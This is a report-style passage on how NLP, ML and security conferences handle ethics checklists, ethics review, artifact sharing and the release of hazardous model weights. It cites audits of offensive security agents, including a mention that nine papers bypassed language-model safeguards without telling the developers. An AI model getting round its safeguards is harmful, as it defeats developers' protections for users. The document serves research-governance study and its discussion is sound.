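Some published forms are nearly empty. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues wrote a survey of language technology for social good, and the *Responsible NLP Checklist* attached to the 2026 version has an answer only for A1, on limitations. A2 and every question from B1 to E1 are blank. A survey runs few experiments, so many of the blanks could mean "not applicable", but A2 is compulsory for all submissions. A slip in the submission form is at least as plausible as indifference, which is unlikely because the survey's first author also led a study of ethics statements in NLP papers. A single form from a paper that releases no model cannot show how often authors leave boxes empty.

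### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from the published forms of 1,809 papers in the main programme and 1,405 in Findings, a companion publication for papers that often have a narrower contribution. They extracted the answers with a language model, then checked 71 papers by hand and found three errors. They sorted every answer into "yes", "no" or "not applicable", so their study gives no rate for blank boxes either.

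In the main programme, 53% of authors did not report discussing risks under A2. Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing the risks of their work. That is too harsh as a general verdict, because ARR expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application, and a new way of scoring translations may have no risks worth discussing. The study also does not separate papers that release a model from the rest, so the 53% figure is weak evidence about hazardous models.

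Among authors who answered "no" to A2, 17.1% left the explanation empty, the highest share for any question, compared with 3.1% for the question on AI assistants. Jinnath and Zhao examined 223 "no" answers to A2, far fewer than the roughly 960 cases (53% of 1,809) in which authors set the question aside. Most of these authors therefore seem to have ticked "not applicable", which requires no explanation.

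Across all questions, 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. Jinnath and Zhao count these as failures but admit that a ten-word answer can be adequate. The NAACL chairs had also told authors in 2022 that they did not need to write long justifications.

Authors contradicted themselves on 281 (15.5%) of the main-programme forms, for example by saying they had used or created no artifacts and then that they had documented them. (The study's abstract gives 6%, but the counts in the body support the higher figure.) Most of these contradictions are probably careless, and ARR could prevent them by disabling the follow-up questions after a "no", as Jinnath and Zhao recommend. They also want a minimum length for justifications, which would get rid of empty ones, but the NeurIPS experiment with a checklist assistant showed how easily a language model can produce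 longer answers that are untrue.

### Do the answers match the papers?

A "yes" on the checklist does not show that the cited section answers the question. Jinnath and Zhao found authors who answered "yes" to A2 and cited a limitations section that covered only technical matters, though they do not say how common this was. They linked most citations to the text of the cited sections and released the result, but left it to others to check whether those sections answer the questions. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a paper on finding inconsistencies in documents, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026) also answered "yes" to A2 and cited the limitations section. That may be a good answer for such a paper, but a reader has to open the section to find out.

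Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous submissions that used the older reproducibility checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and reviewers also tended to rate them as more reproducible. Some authors had given the same answer to every question. Magnusson and colleagues concluded that reviewers were judging the contents of the papers, as the organisers intended, rather than scoring the checklist. That is reassuring about the reviewers, but it also suggests that a poor answer on the form may have little consequence for authors if the paper is good.

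In *ACL Ready*, Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that drafts checklist answers from a paper's source files. Thirteen evaluators each took one paper and compared the assistant's answers with the authors' own. The group did not calculate an accuracy score, because the source files often came from a different version of the paper than the one the conference published. For a later version of the tool, *ConfReady* (2025), the group assembled 1,975 checklist responses and tested several systems on part of them. None of this work measures how often authors accurately describe a model's risks or release.

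### Ethics statements in ACL papers

Many authors also write a separate ethics section, which gives them more room than the form. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, found such a section in 90 of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021 (15.7%). At ACL 2022 the share was 23.3%.

They read the 90 sections and noted whether each mentioned certain topics, without judging how well it discussed them. Benefits appeared in 74% of the sections, possible harms in 52%, and harms to vulnerable groups in 23%. A fifth mentioned none of these and consisted mostly of disclaimers, for instance that the work had no risks or that the authors had paid their annotators fairly. Misuse was one of several things counted as harms, so it has no separate figure.

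Of the 90 papers, 48 had gone through ethics review. Their ethics sections averaged 46 lines and 69% discussed harms, compared with 26 lines and 43% for the other papers. Ethics reviewers may have caused some of this difference, since they could make acceptance depend on changes to the paper. But reviewers presumably also flag papers that have more harms to discuss. Benotti and Blackburn doubt that forcing everyone to write an ethics section is useful, and worry that the section could become a template that supervisors teach to new students.

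Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, built a larger collection of 1,580 statements, 480 from 2022 and 1,100 from 2023. They searched for typical headings, so they may have missed some statements. Most of the statements were disclaimers, and in more than a third of the papers the authors named no ethical issue. The issues that authors named most often included misuse, bias and privacy.

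Karamolegkou and colleagues also have a category for steps that authors had already taken. In their example, authors would share a dataset only with people who filled in and signed an agreement, which is effectively a gated release. They do not report how many authors did this, or whether anyone did it for a model.

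## What security conferences require

Computer security researchers study attacks on systems that other people rely on. Their experiments can hurt those people directly, and criminals can use a published attack against anyone who runs the same software. Some security conferences therefore expect authors to explain why publishing is the right decision, which goes further than the NeurIPS and ACL checklists. These conferences also press authors hard to share their files, including trained models.

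### Botnets, vendors and the Menlo Report

An early dispute was over whether researchers should infiltrate botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Researchers could learn a lot this way, but the computers belonged to people who had never agreed to take part. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues date the first papers on the question to 2009. Their history draws on 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 security researchers.

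The debate led to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It sets out four principles for computing research: respect for persons, which includes informed consent; beneficence, which involves weighing harms against benefits; justice; and respect for law and the public interest. Conferences were slow to adopt it. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in one sentence. In 2022, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) became the first of the four leading conferences to cite the Menlo Report.

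There was a scandal in 2021 when IEEE S&P accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its maintainers' consent. Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned this case, more than mentioned any other, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

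Security researchers also practise coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) explains that publishing before a repair exists exposes users to attack, but so does keeping quiet, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, unless there are strong reasons to wait. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* requires authors to report it by the deadline for replying to their reviews.

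Coordinated disclosure works when somebody can repair the product, because the repair makes the published attack much less useful. It works poorly for a dangerous model. The hypothetical security group's model, which breaks into web servers, could exploit flaws in many companies' products. The group could report the flaws it knows about, but the model might find others later, and no company can fix copies of the weights on other people's computers.

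### Ethics rules at six conferences

Four more conferences have ethics rules for 2026 in their calls for papers: ACM CCS, a general conference on computer and communications security; ACM ASIACCS, its Asian counterpart; IEEE Euro S&P, the European counterpart of IEEE S&P; and NDSS, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | What authors must address | Misuse by others |
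|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Compulsory | Effects on everyone concerned, harms reduced and not reduced, reasons for doing and publishing the research | Guidance on tools that help both attackers and defenders |
| IEEE S&P | Compulsory, but can read "None" | Newly found flaws, risks to people, sensitive data | No specific rule |
| ACM CCS | Compulsory if the work raises ethical concerns | Risks against benefits, and steps to reduce harm | Follows the USENIX guidance |
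| NDSS | Optional | Negative consequences of doing and publishing the research | Only under the general duty |
| IEEE Euro S&P | None; authors use the body of the paper | Harms from doing and publishing the research | Only under the general duty |
| ACM ASIACCS | None | Ethical and legal concerns, including critical flaws or exploits | No specific rule |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper if its authors have not adequately addressed ethical concerns. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the same six sets of rules and classifies NDSS and Euro S&P as requiring authors to weigh benefits against harms. That is a generous reading, because both conferences tell authors to address harms and neither mentions benefits.

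USENIX is the most demanding. In an appendix of up to one page, authors consider everyone the research might affect, including society at large, and describe which harms they have reduced and which they have not. They justify the decision to do the research separately from the decision to publish it. The organisers warn authors not to pick the decision they want and then look for an argument to support it, and add that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. Approval from a university's review board is not enough, because the organisers do not expect such boards to understand security research well.

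When registering a paper, authors also attest that their plans for after publication are ethical. This would cover a plan to release a model's weights later, although USENIX's ethics guidance does not mention weights. Its closest example is software that finds vulnerabilities faster, which both attackers and defenders could use. USENIX asks authors to "think broadly" about such effects but gives no test for deciding when a tool is too dangerous to release.

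IEEE S&P requires every paper to include an ethics section but asks for less in it. The hypothetical security group tested its model on its own servers, so its experiments involved no human subjects or personal data. If the model also found no new flaws, the group could argue for writing "None" even though the weights would help an intruder, but a reviewer could still object.

USENIX made the ethics section compulsory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of papers in the first submission cycle were rejected, mainly for leaving the section out. More than half of their interviewees said that writing such sections helped them reflect on their research, but two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write it.

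Some people support a universal requirement because they think the worst problems occur in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to their work. An optional section does little to reach those authors. Others think the requirement wastes the time of people doing low-risk work, such as theoretical cryptography.

USENIX has since moved towards the second view. In its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess ethics and can ask authors for more information. ACM ASIACCS is moving the other way. In its *Call for Papers* for 2027, it tells authors to add a separate ethics appendix if their work may raise concerns.

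### Sharing the model with reviewers and the public

Security conferences also want other researchers to be able to check authors' results. NDSS and IEEE S&P strongly encourage authors to share artifacts. Euro S&P expects public release under an open-source licence by default, with exceptions for material such as malware samples. At ASIACCS, authors make code, models and data available to reviewers unless they give a good reason not to.

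USENIX made sharing artifacts a condition of acceptance in 2026. Authors list their artifacts in an open science appendix and provide them when they submit the paper. If they withhold an artifact, they must explain why, and if the reviewers are not convinced, the authors must share it or have the paper rejected. The rule therefore requires a group to justify keeping a hazardous model private, but not to justify publishing it.

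Conferences accept danger as a reason for withholding material, but their wording reflects the field's experience with flaws that can be fixed. In its 2026 call, USENIX gives the example of keeping a method from attackers until defences are in place, and ACM CCS refers to the risk of releasing attack methods "prematurely". A hazardous model, though, may never become safe to release. For 2027, USENIX uses a broader phrase, "adversarial risk", which does not suggest that the risk is temporary.

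Authors can also restrict access to sensitive artifacts. USENIX recommends the restricted-access option on sites such as Zenodo, a public archive for research files. Zenodo keeps the files permanently and lets the authors control who gets them. Authors must still publish everything that is not sensitive, and USENIX will withdraw its acceptance of the paper if they restrict those files too.

For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit artifacts for review if at all possible, even ones they will never make public. The acceptable reasons it lists for withholding them are legal, such as a confidentiality agreement. Authors must share the files through an anonymous link that does not track visitors, so they cannot identify the reviewers. This is sensible for most artifacts, but with a hazardous model it means the authors cannot tell who has downloaded the weights or whether someone has passed on the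 link.

ACM CCS has similar rules on anonymity. Reviewers who download artifacts for their own purposes face removal and possible bans, but the organisers would struggle to catch them without access logs. If files are too large to host anonymously, such as datasets of more than a gigabyte, authors can provide a smaller sample. If that is impossible, one of the conference's track chairs may be able to host the files. The invented group's checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes.

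After acceptance, a committee checks that the artifacts are available and, if the authors wish, that they work. USENIX tells committee members to keep everything confidential and to retain no part of an artifact after the evaluation. This is the closest that any of the six conferences comes to a rule on storing weights, but it applies only to the evaluators' copies.

### An audit of 54 papers on offensive agents

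Happe and Cito examined how researchers who build offensive security agents write about ethics. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. Because many researchers in this field publish only preprints, they also followed citations to two early papers, one of them their own, and added 19 of the 186 papers they found that way, for a total of 54. They included only papers that presented an agent as the main contribution and reported tests of it, and they excluded benchmarks and chatbots that only give advice.

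Happe and Cito assessed the papers on eleven points, ten of them based on the Menlo Report and the conferences' 2026 rules. The eleventh was whether authors had considered how better language models would change the effects of their work. For most points, they recorded whether a paper addressed the point explicitly, partly or not at all. Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers independently, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement.

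Authors recognised dual use in 57% of the papers, sometimes only in passing, and reported a concrete mitigation in eight (15%). A mitigation counted as concrete if the authors reported a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to the company responsible, restricted access to their agent for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Including general advice, such as keeping systems updated, raises the share to about a third.

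Authors paid much more attention to safety in the laboratory. In 91% of the papers, they described some protection for the experiment, such as isolating the test network or having a person approve the agent's actions. These measures can stop an agent from attacking the wrong computer during a test, but a criminal who obtains the software can leave them out. Only 7% of authors explicitly weighed harms against benefits and explained their decision to go ahead.

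Source code was released for 21 papers (39%), and another six (11%) included attack prompts but not the full code. For four papers (7%), the researchers withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons. The remaining 23 (43%) didn't mention availability. All four papers with security restrictions were preprints from the citation search, and none were among the 35 published papers. With so few cases, this may be chance, but it gives no sign that peer review made authors more careful.

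Authors who released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than those who did not (70% versus 44%), so awareness of the danger evidently did not stop them from publishing. Some may have thought, perhaps correctly, that defenders would benefit more than attackers or that their agents added little to existing tools.

In nine papers, researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. Coordinated disclosure would have been possible, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can update. Happe and Cito think researchers treat such bypasses as a routine by-product of their experiments.

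The audit does not show whether the 2026 rules work, because most of the papers are older than the rules, and many of the published ones appeared in journals or at smaller conferences that the six sets of rules do not cover. Happe and Cito also recorded only what the papers contain. A group could have warned a company, or kept its code private for safety, without mentioning it. Happe and Cito calculate that 30% of the papers would still lack any countermeasure even if all 23 silent groups had withheld their code for safety and general advice counted as a countermeasure.

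The audit covers the release of source code and prompts but has no separate category for weights, so the 39% figure is little help in estimating how often researchers publish a dangerous model.

### Justifying a release and disclosing one

The careless authors in the earlier example could have completed the NeurIPS or ACL checklist simply by disclosing that they were releasing their weights without safeguards. USENIX in 2026 would have required them to consider the owners of vulnerable servers, admit that they had done nothing to reduce the harm to those owners, and argue that publishing was still right. Reviewers could have recommended rejection if they found the argument weak.

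This duty is stronger, but it concerns the decision to publish the research as a whole. Authors could justify the paper well, for instance by arguing that defenders need to know what such models can do, and barely discuss whether to release the weights to everyone. Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, since authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms. They want conferences to ask directly about the conditions of release and help for defenders.

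The timing also weakens the duty. In the second submission cycle for USENIX Security 2026, authors submitted papers and artifacts on 5 February and received decisions on 14 May. Authors who chose to share their weights had to put them online, at least behind an anonymous link, 98 days before they learned whether the reviewers accepted their reasons for sharing them.

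## How a paper is flagged and what ethics reviewers can do

A worrying checklist answer has little effect unless somebody acts on it. At NeurIPS and ARR, a paper flagged for ethical concerns can be sent to ethics reviewers, who advise the decision-makers but cannot reject the paper themselves. They normally know only what the authors have written about the model's release.

### From flag to decision at NeurIPS

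Every reviewer answers a question about ethical concerns on the review form. The 2026 NeurIPS form has ten boxes for the answer. One is for no concerns or very minor ones, one is for a clear major concern, and each of the other eight is for a major concern in a particular area, such as safety and security, on which the reviewer would like an expert's opinion. The form in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) had a single item for ethical issues of any kind.

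NeurIPS now wants reviewers to request an ethics review when they are unsure whether a paper has an ethical problem, and to go straight to the area chair when the problem is clear. One of its two examples of a clear problem is a paper that doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method. NeurIPS leaves open whether the authors should then revise the final version or be rejected and encouraged to submit elsewhere. A paper that releases a dangerous model without discussing misuse may therefore never reach an ethics reviewer, while one that discusses the danger but proposes weak safeguards quite possibly will. This saves experts' time, but it relies on an area chair who probably knows more about machine learning than about pathogens or hacking.

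NeurIPS also reserves flags for concerns that would justify rejection if true, so reviewers who request an ethics review should not lower their score while it is pending. A reviewer who finds a release plan merely sloppy would presumably leave a comment instead.

Area chairs check that questionable papers have been flagged, and ethics reviewers then in effect join the paper's committee. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asks each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, either in the main period from 6 to 20 July or in an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August. Authors receive their reviews on 22 July, so they can normally answer the ethics reviews along with the others. Authors leave the discussion on 3 August and reviewers finish on 10 August, so an emergency review could arrive after both dates. NeurIPS promises authors a chance to respond to late reviews but sets no dates.

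NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, which ethics reviewers confirm or refute. They also look for concerns that the main reviewers missed, judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, and suggest further measures. The authors don't have to eliminate the risk. NeurIPS expects ethics reviewers to find no concern in some papers.

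The main reviewers and the area chair read the advice, the authors reply to it, and the program committee alone decides. NeurIPS says the process is not disciplinary or punitive. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is. NeurIPS says that when this has happened, the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

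NeurIPS does not publicly label papers that reviewers have flagged, and an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to publish the review. This protects authors from accusations that may be unfounded, but also prevents outsiders from counting how many flags concern a released model.

### Triage at ACL Rolling Review

At ACL Rolling Review (ARR), area chairs can flag a paper early in the cycle, and reviewers can flag it when they read it closely. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, tell them to justify the flag in writing. The paper then goes to the ethics chairs, who coordinate the ethics review process (ARR, *Peer review process participants*). They make an initial assessment and send only some papers on for a full ethics review. Under ACL's *ethical review recommendations*, they can also write a review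 themselves.

For the 2025 conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* gave the ethics chairs a target of 48 hours for triage. They were to recruit at least 150 active ethics reviewers and assign two to each paper where possible. The reviewers' advice then went to the program chairs and area chairs, possibly as late as 48 hours before authors learned the decisions. Advice that late leaves enough time to make acceptance conditional on a gated release, but hardly enough to negotiate the details with the authors.

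Ethics reviewers at ACL Rolling Review (ARR) look for a "substantial ethical issue", which ARR's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines as an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of research on language. For each issue, the reviewer names the part of the ACL code of ethics that applies and suggests a remedy. ARR asks reviewers not to rely on national laws, because the authors may live in another country.

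A threshold tied to the field's norms is hard to apply to released models. Publishing weights is normal, so a reviewer would have to argue that the model adds an unusual risk. That should be possible for a model that breaks into web servers, but it is harder for one whose safety training has been removed, since thousands of such models are already online, as Casper and colleagues found.

An ARR ethics reviewer can recommend withholding a model. In one of ARR's sample reviews, the authors have built a system that could reveal, rightly or wrongly, that someone is gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is "to promise not to release their model, data and code". The reviewer does not ask who already has copies, and ARR gives no instructions for checking that authors keep such a promise.

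### The category for a dangerous checkpoint

The category a reviewer ticks helps determine which ethics reviewers read the paper. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers matched papers to ethics reviewers by area of expertise. (Samy Bengio, who co-chaired that process, is not the Bengio of the *International AI Safety Report*.) Of the 105 ethics reviewers the organisers recruited, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness, for which 34 papers were flagged. Only 47 had expertise in inappropriate applications and impact, the most frequently flagged category, with 52 papers.

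That category is broad. The organisers gave human rights as its example, but it would also cover a model that designs toxins, which an expert on surveillance law may know little about. None of the seven categories in 2021 required knowledge of biology, weapons or computer intrusion.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a similar list, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces with the rest of the 2026 review form. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) includes another version, used in an experiment where language models reviewed submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). That list comes from the experiment's prompts rather than an official form, but its wording is more specific than most, and it refers to the NeurIPS Code of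 Ethics by name.

| Form | Nearest category for releasing a hazardous model | Nearest category for storing it insecurely |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Privacy and security (example: consent) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Safety and security | Safety and security |
| ICML 2026 | Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Privacy and security (example: personally identifiable information) |
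| List used by Fichtl and colleagues | Inappropriate potential applications and impact, or failure to comply with the Code of Ethics (example: lack of safeguards) | Privacy and security (examples: consent, surveillance, data storage) |
| ARR | The reviewer's written justification | The reviewer's written justification |

Reviewers can raise concerns about a release on every form. NeurIPS improved its form by making safety and security a separate category from data privacy. ICML's form has no safety category, but it has an "Other" box and space for an explanation.

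Insecure model storage fits the flagging categories less well. In the only list that mentions storage, it appears under data problems, next to consent and surveillance, while missing safeguards come under a different heading. A reviewer who learned that a dangerous checkpoint was on a shared drive could tick either box. Ticking the data box could send the paper to a privacy expert, who would look for personal information in the files and might find none.

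### What ethics reviewers receive

Ethics reviewers work from the documents the authors submit. At NeurIPS, these are the anonymous paper, its appendices and checklist, and an optional supplementary archive. Because reviewers do not know who the authors are, NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) tell them to consider what the authors have disclosed in those documents. ACL Rolling Review gives its ethics reviewers much the same material but says the paper should stand on its own.

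Ethics reviewers would need an anonymous link to see a large checkpoint, and NeurIPS warns them that links can lead to unsafe files or record their IP addresses. Reviewers who follow the link see only the copy the authors chose to show them, not the project folder, the list of people who can open it, or the settings of the model's future public download page.

In 2023, NeurIPS suggested that reviewers judging a paper's potential for misuse consider whether the authors had communicated this potential, and whether anyone could restrict the distribution of a system that misbehaves or deactivate it. Nobody can do either for a model whose weights anyone can download. An ethics reviewer could use this to argue for a gated release, although NeurIPS only listed these as points reviewers "may wish to consider".

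Finding the release plan can also take time. Bengio and colleagues did not require ethics reviewers to read papers in full, but reviewers who didn't found it hard to judge whether authors had thought about the ethical issues, even with the section numbers authors gave in the checklist. In a paper with a long appendix, the only statement about the weights might be one line in a section on reproducibility.

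Ethics reviewers can ask for any missing information. For the invented security model, a good reviewer would ask who has the weights now, whether the group has already uploaded them, and who will approve requests for access. The authors can answer in writing during the response period. If they say that only two people have copies, the reviewer has no way to verify it.

In 2021, ethics reviewers mostly recommended changes to the text, often asking authors to reflect on an issue and discuss it in the paper. Some also recommended new experiments, a different dataset, better documentation, or restrictions on distributing data or code. Bengio and colleagues do not mention restrictions on weights, though a restriction on code would often serve the same purpose. When a concern was serious enough, the chairs made acceptance conditional on the changes, and the ethics reviewers helped set the conditions.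 Apart from rejection, conditional acceptance is the outcome of ethics review that gives authors the strongest reason to change a release.

### Would another committee have flagged the same paper?

All of this depends on a reviewer or chair noticing the problem. The best test of whether they do so consistently is an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes. The program chairs duplicated a random 10% of submissions and assigned the two copies of each to separate reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs, without telling them about the experiment. When the first reviews went out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

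Committees flagged 23 papers in one set of copies and 22 in the other. Only 3 papers were in both groups.

Some overlap would occur even if committees flagged papers at random. The share of papers with a flag was 23/882 in one set and 22/882 in the other, so the expected number with two flags is:

882 × (23/882) × (22/882) = 506/882 ≈ 0.6

The real overlap was about five times as large as random flagging would produce. Three or more matches would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other did too only about 13% of the time (3 out of 23, or 3 out of 22), compared with 2.5% for papers in general. With just three matches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 34%.

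The committees were not much better at agreeing on the best work. One picked 29 papers for a talk or other special mention and the other picked 25, and again only 3 were the same. Ordinary acceptances were more consistent, since each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other did. Reviewers seem to be unreliable at rare judgments in general, whether they are looking for excellence or for danger.

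The experiment covers every kind of flag, including complaints about plagiarism. Reviewers might agree more often about a model that breaks into servers, because the danger is obvious from the title, and less often about a biological design model presented as a tool for medicine. NeurIPS has since adopted a Code of Ethics and rewritten the form, so the 13% figure may not hold in 2026.

Even so, flags tend to come from one person. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, read the complete review histories of 25 ICLR papers that had received ethics flags. In most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and the others discussed technical matters. Nishi and colleagues chose the papers to cover a range of cases, so the sample is not random. But a paper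 that releases a hazardous model could easily pass without a flag if all its reviewers focus on technical matters.

### Ethics reviewers disagree too

Ethics reviewers often disagreed in 2021 about whether a flagged paper had an ethical issue. Each paper was assigned two ethics reviewers, and Bengio and colleagues report that for 61% of papers, at least one of them ticked a box to say that there was no issue. The other reviewer agreed in 58% of those cases and saw an issue in 42%.

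These figures imply that both reviewers saw an issue in 39% of papers, neither saw one in about 35%, and they split on about 26%. They therefore agreed on 74% of papers. Two people who ticked the box as often as the reviewers did, but at random, would have agreed on 50%, so the experts did clearly better than chance. Still, on roughly one paper in four, the committee received contradictory advice about whether there was a problem.

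They also disagreed about whether authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of papers, at least one ethics reviewer said they had not, and in 43% of those cases the other said they had. The form was probably confusing, because if both reviewers found no issue in 35% of papers, then for at least 17% of papers a reviewer said the authors had not acknowledged an issue that neither reviewer thought existed.

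The 35% is a rough measure of false positives, meaning unnecessary flags. Some reviewers flagged papers they simply disliked, for example because the authors presented the results badly. Others reported plagiarism, which the organisers had mistakenly listed as an ethical issue and which should have gone to the program chairs.

Either kind of error could occur with a paper on a hazardous model. Two ethics reviewers might disagree about whether the model gives an attacker real help, a technical question on which security experts also differ. The program committee would then have to decide between them with no more information than the reviewers had.

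### Searching for papers that reviewers missed

Nobody knows how many papers reviewers should have flagged but didn't. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs found some of these papers by searching the submissions for keywords. Some used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. Others dealt with surveillance or with generating biometric data, such as faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs run systematic searches early and send the papers they find to ethics review without waiting for a reviewer to flag them.

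A search for words like "pathogen", "toxin", "exploit" and "penetration testing", combined with "weights" or "checkpoint", would find many papers on biological design and offensive security, including some that release hazardous models. Searching is less reliable for dangerous abilities than for withdrawn datasets, because almost any paper that uses a withdrawn dataset contains its name, while a dangerous ability has no fixed name. The search could miss a model that designs toxins if its authors write only about enzymes and therapies. It would also find authors who discuss misuse at length more easily than authors who have never thought about it.

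The search would also produce many false alarms. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions and had 56 ethics reviewers, according to Kim and colleagues. If each reviewer took five papers, the limit at NeurIPS, and two reviewed each paper, they could cover 140 papers, or 0.6% of submissions.

Suppose, for illustration, that 25 of the submissions released a hazardous model. A search that found 20 of these and wrongly picked out 2% of the other papers would return about 513 papers. Only one in 26 of those would release a hazardous model, and the total would be more than three times what the ethics reviewers could handle. A conference would need to sort the results before passing them to ethics reviewers, as ARR's ethics chairs do with flags.

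The checklists could help with the sorting. At NeurIPS, a chair could start with biology or security papers whose authors answer "yes" on new assets and "no" or "not applicable" on safeguards. This would catch the careless authors in the earlier example but miss a group that described a weak safeguard and ticked "yes".

Language models could also read every submission and identify what the authors release, what it can do and who can get it. This should work better than a keyword search, because a release plan can take many forms. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's reviews covered 46% of the concerns that human reviewers treated as essential, and 12% of the minor ones. Their study tested general criticism rather than ethics flags, and current models are stronger. The conference would have to run the system itself, since NeurIPS forbids reviewers from putting submissions into tools it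 has not approved. No system could find a release that the paper doesn't mention.

### Advice or enforcement

The people who built these processes mostly wanted to teach authors about ethics. Bengio and colleagues wrote that they aimed to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. They assigned ethics reviewers even to papers that were certain to be rejected on technical grounds, because those authors could still use the advice in later work. NeurIPS (2022) likewise described its ethics reviews as a way to inform authors so they could address concerns in an open discussion. In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS added that ethics should "guide, not limit scientific discovery and advancement".

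This approach makes sense because ethics reviewers depend on what authors disclose, and authors who expect punishment will disclose less. The 2021 experiment also suggests that penalties based on a single flag would be close to random, since most papers flagged by one committee would not have been flagged by another. There is some evidence that authors engage with the advice. They replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews that Bengio and colleagues counted (31%), and some made significant improvements to their papers.

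Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn that flagging too many papers burdens the review process and could hold back valuable research. The vast majority of ARR's flags had come with no justification, or with an entry such as "None". They also tell reviewers not to flag a paper merely because it lacks an ethics section, has a badly completed checklist, uses human annotators, deals with a high-stakes field such as medicine, or involves a dataset with potential for dual use.

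This is sensible advice for the papers they had in mind, most of which involve data. But they give no example of a model whose release calls for a full review. A reviewer who is unsure about a dual-use model has read several reasons not to flag it and may well decide not to.

The argument for a stricter process is that authors cannot recall a model checkpoint after releasing it, whereas they can add a paragraph on bias to the final version of a paper and lose nothing by the delay. A process that relies on persuasion also gives authors little reason to act after a rejection, and they can submit the paper elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and what they did about it. An independent ethics reviewer could then reexamine the concern without telling the main reviewers.

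This proposal is more attractive because repeated flags are rare. If a second committee has only a 13% chance of flagging the same paper, a concern will usually disappear when the authors resubmit. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, for the good reason that they could reveal the authors' names. A confidential declaration would avoid this problem, though it would depend on authors being honest.

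Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before authors submit the full paper, while they can still change how they collect data and design experiments. For a hazardous model, this review could happen before training, when a group can still decide where to keep its checkpoints. It would give a small pool of volunteers a second round of work. Nishi and colleagues also want ethics reviewers to know the paper's field, because authors tend to dismiss criticism they see as a misunderstanding.

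Inconsistent flags are a strong argument against punishing authors on one reviewer's word, but a much weaker one against sending more papers to experts. An unnecessary ethics review takes two volunteers a few hours and requires a reply from the authors, while missing a necessary one could leave a dangerous model online permanently. A conference could require ethics review for every paper that releases weights in a few named fields, such as biological design and offensive security, and leave other papers to reviewers' judgment. It could then reject a paper on ethical grounds only if experts in the field agree that the release is dangerous and the authors refuse to change it.

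## How often papers are flagged, and with what result

NeurIPS reviewers flagged between 2.9% and 5.5% of submissions for ethics review each year from 2021 to 2024. Rates at the ACL conferences look similar or somewhat higher, though most of these conferences report the number of flags without the total number of submissions. Conferences reject very few flagged papers on ethical grounds. None reports how many flags concerned a hazardous model, so that number can only be estimated roughly from broader categories.

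### The counts

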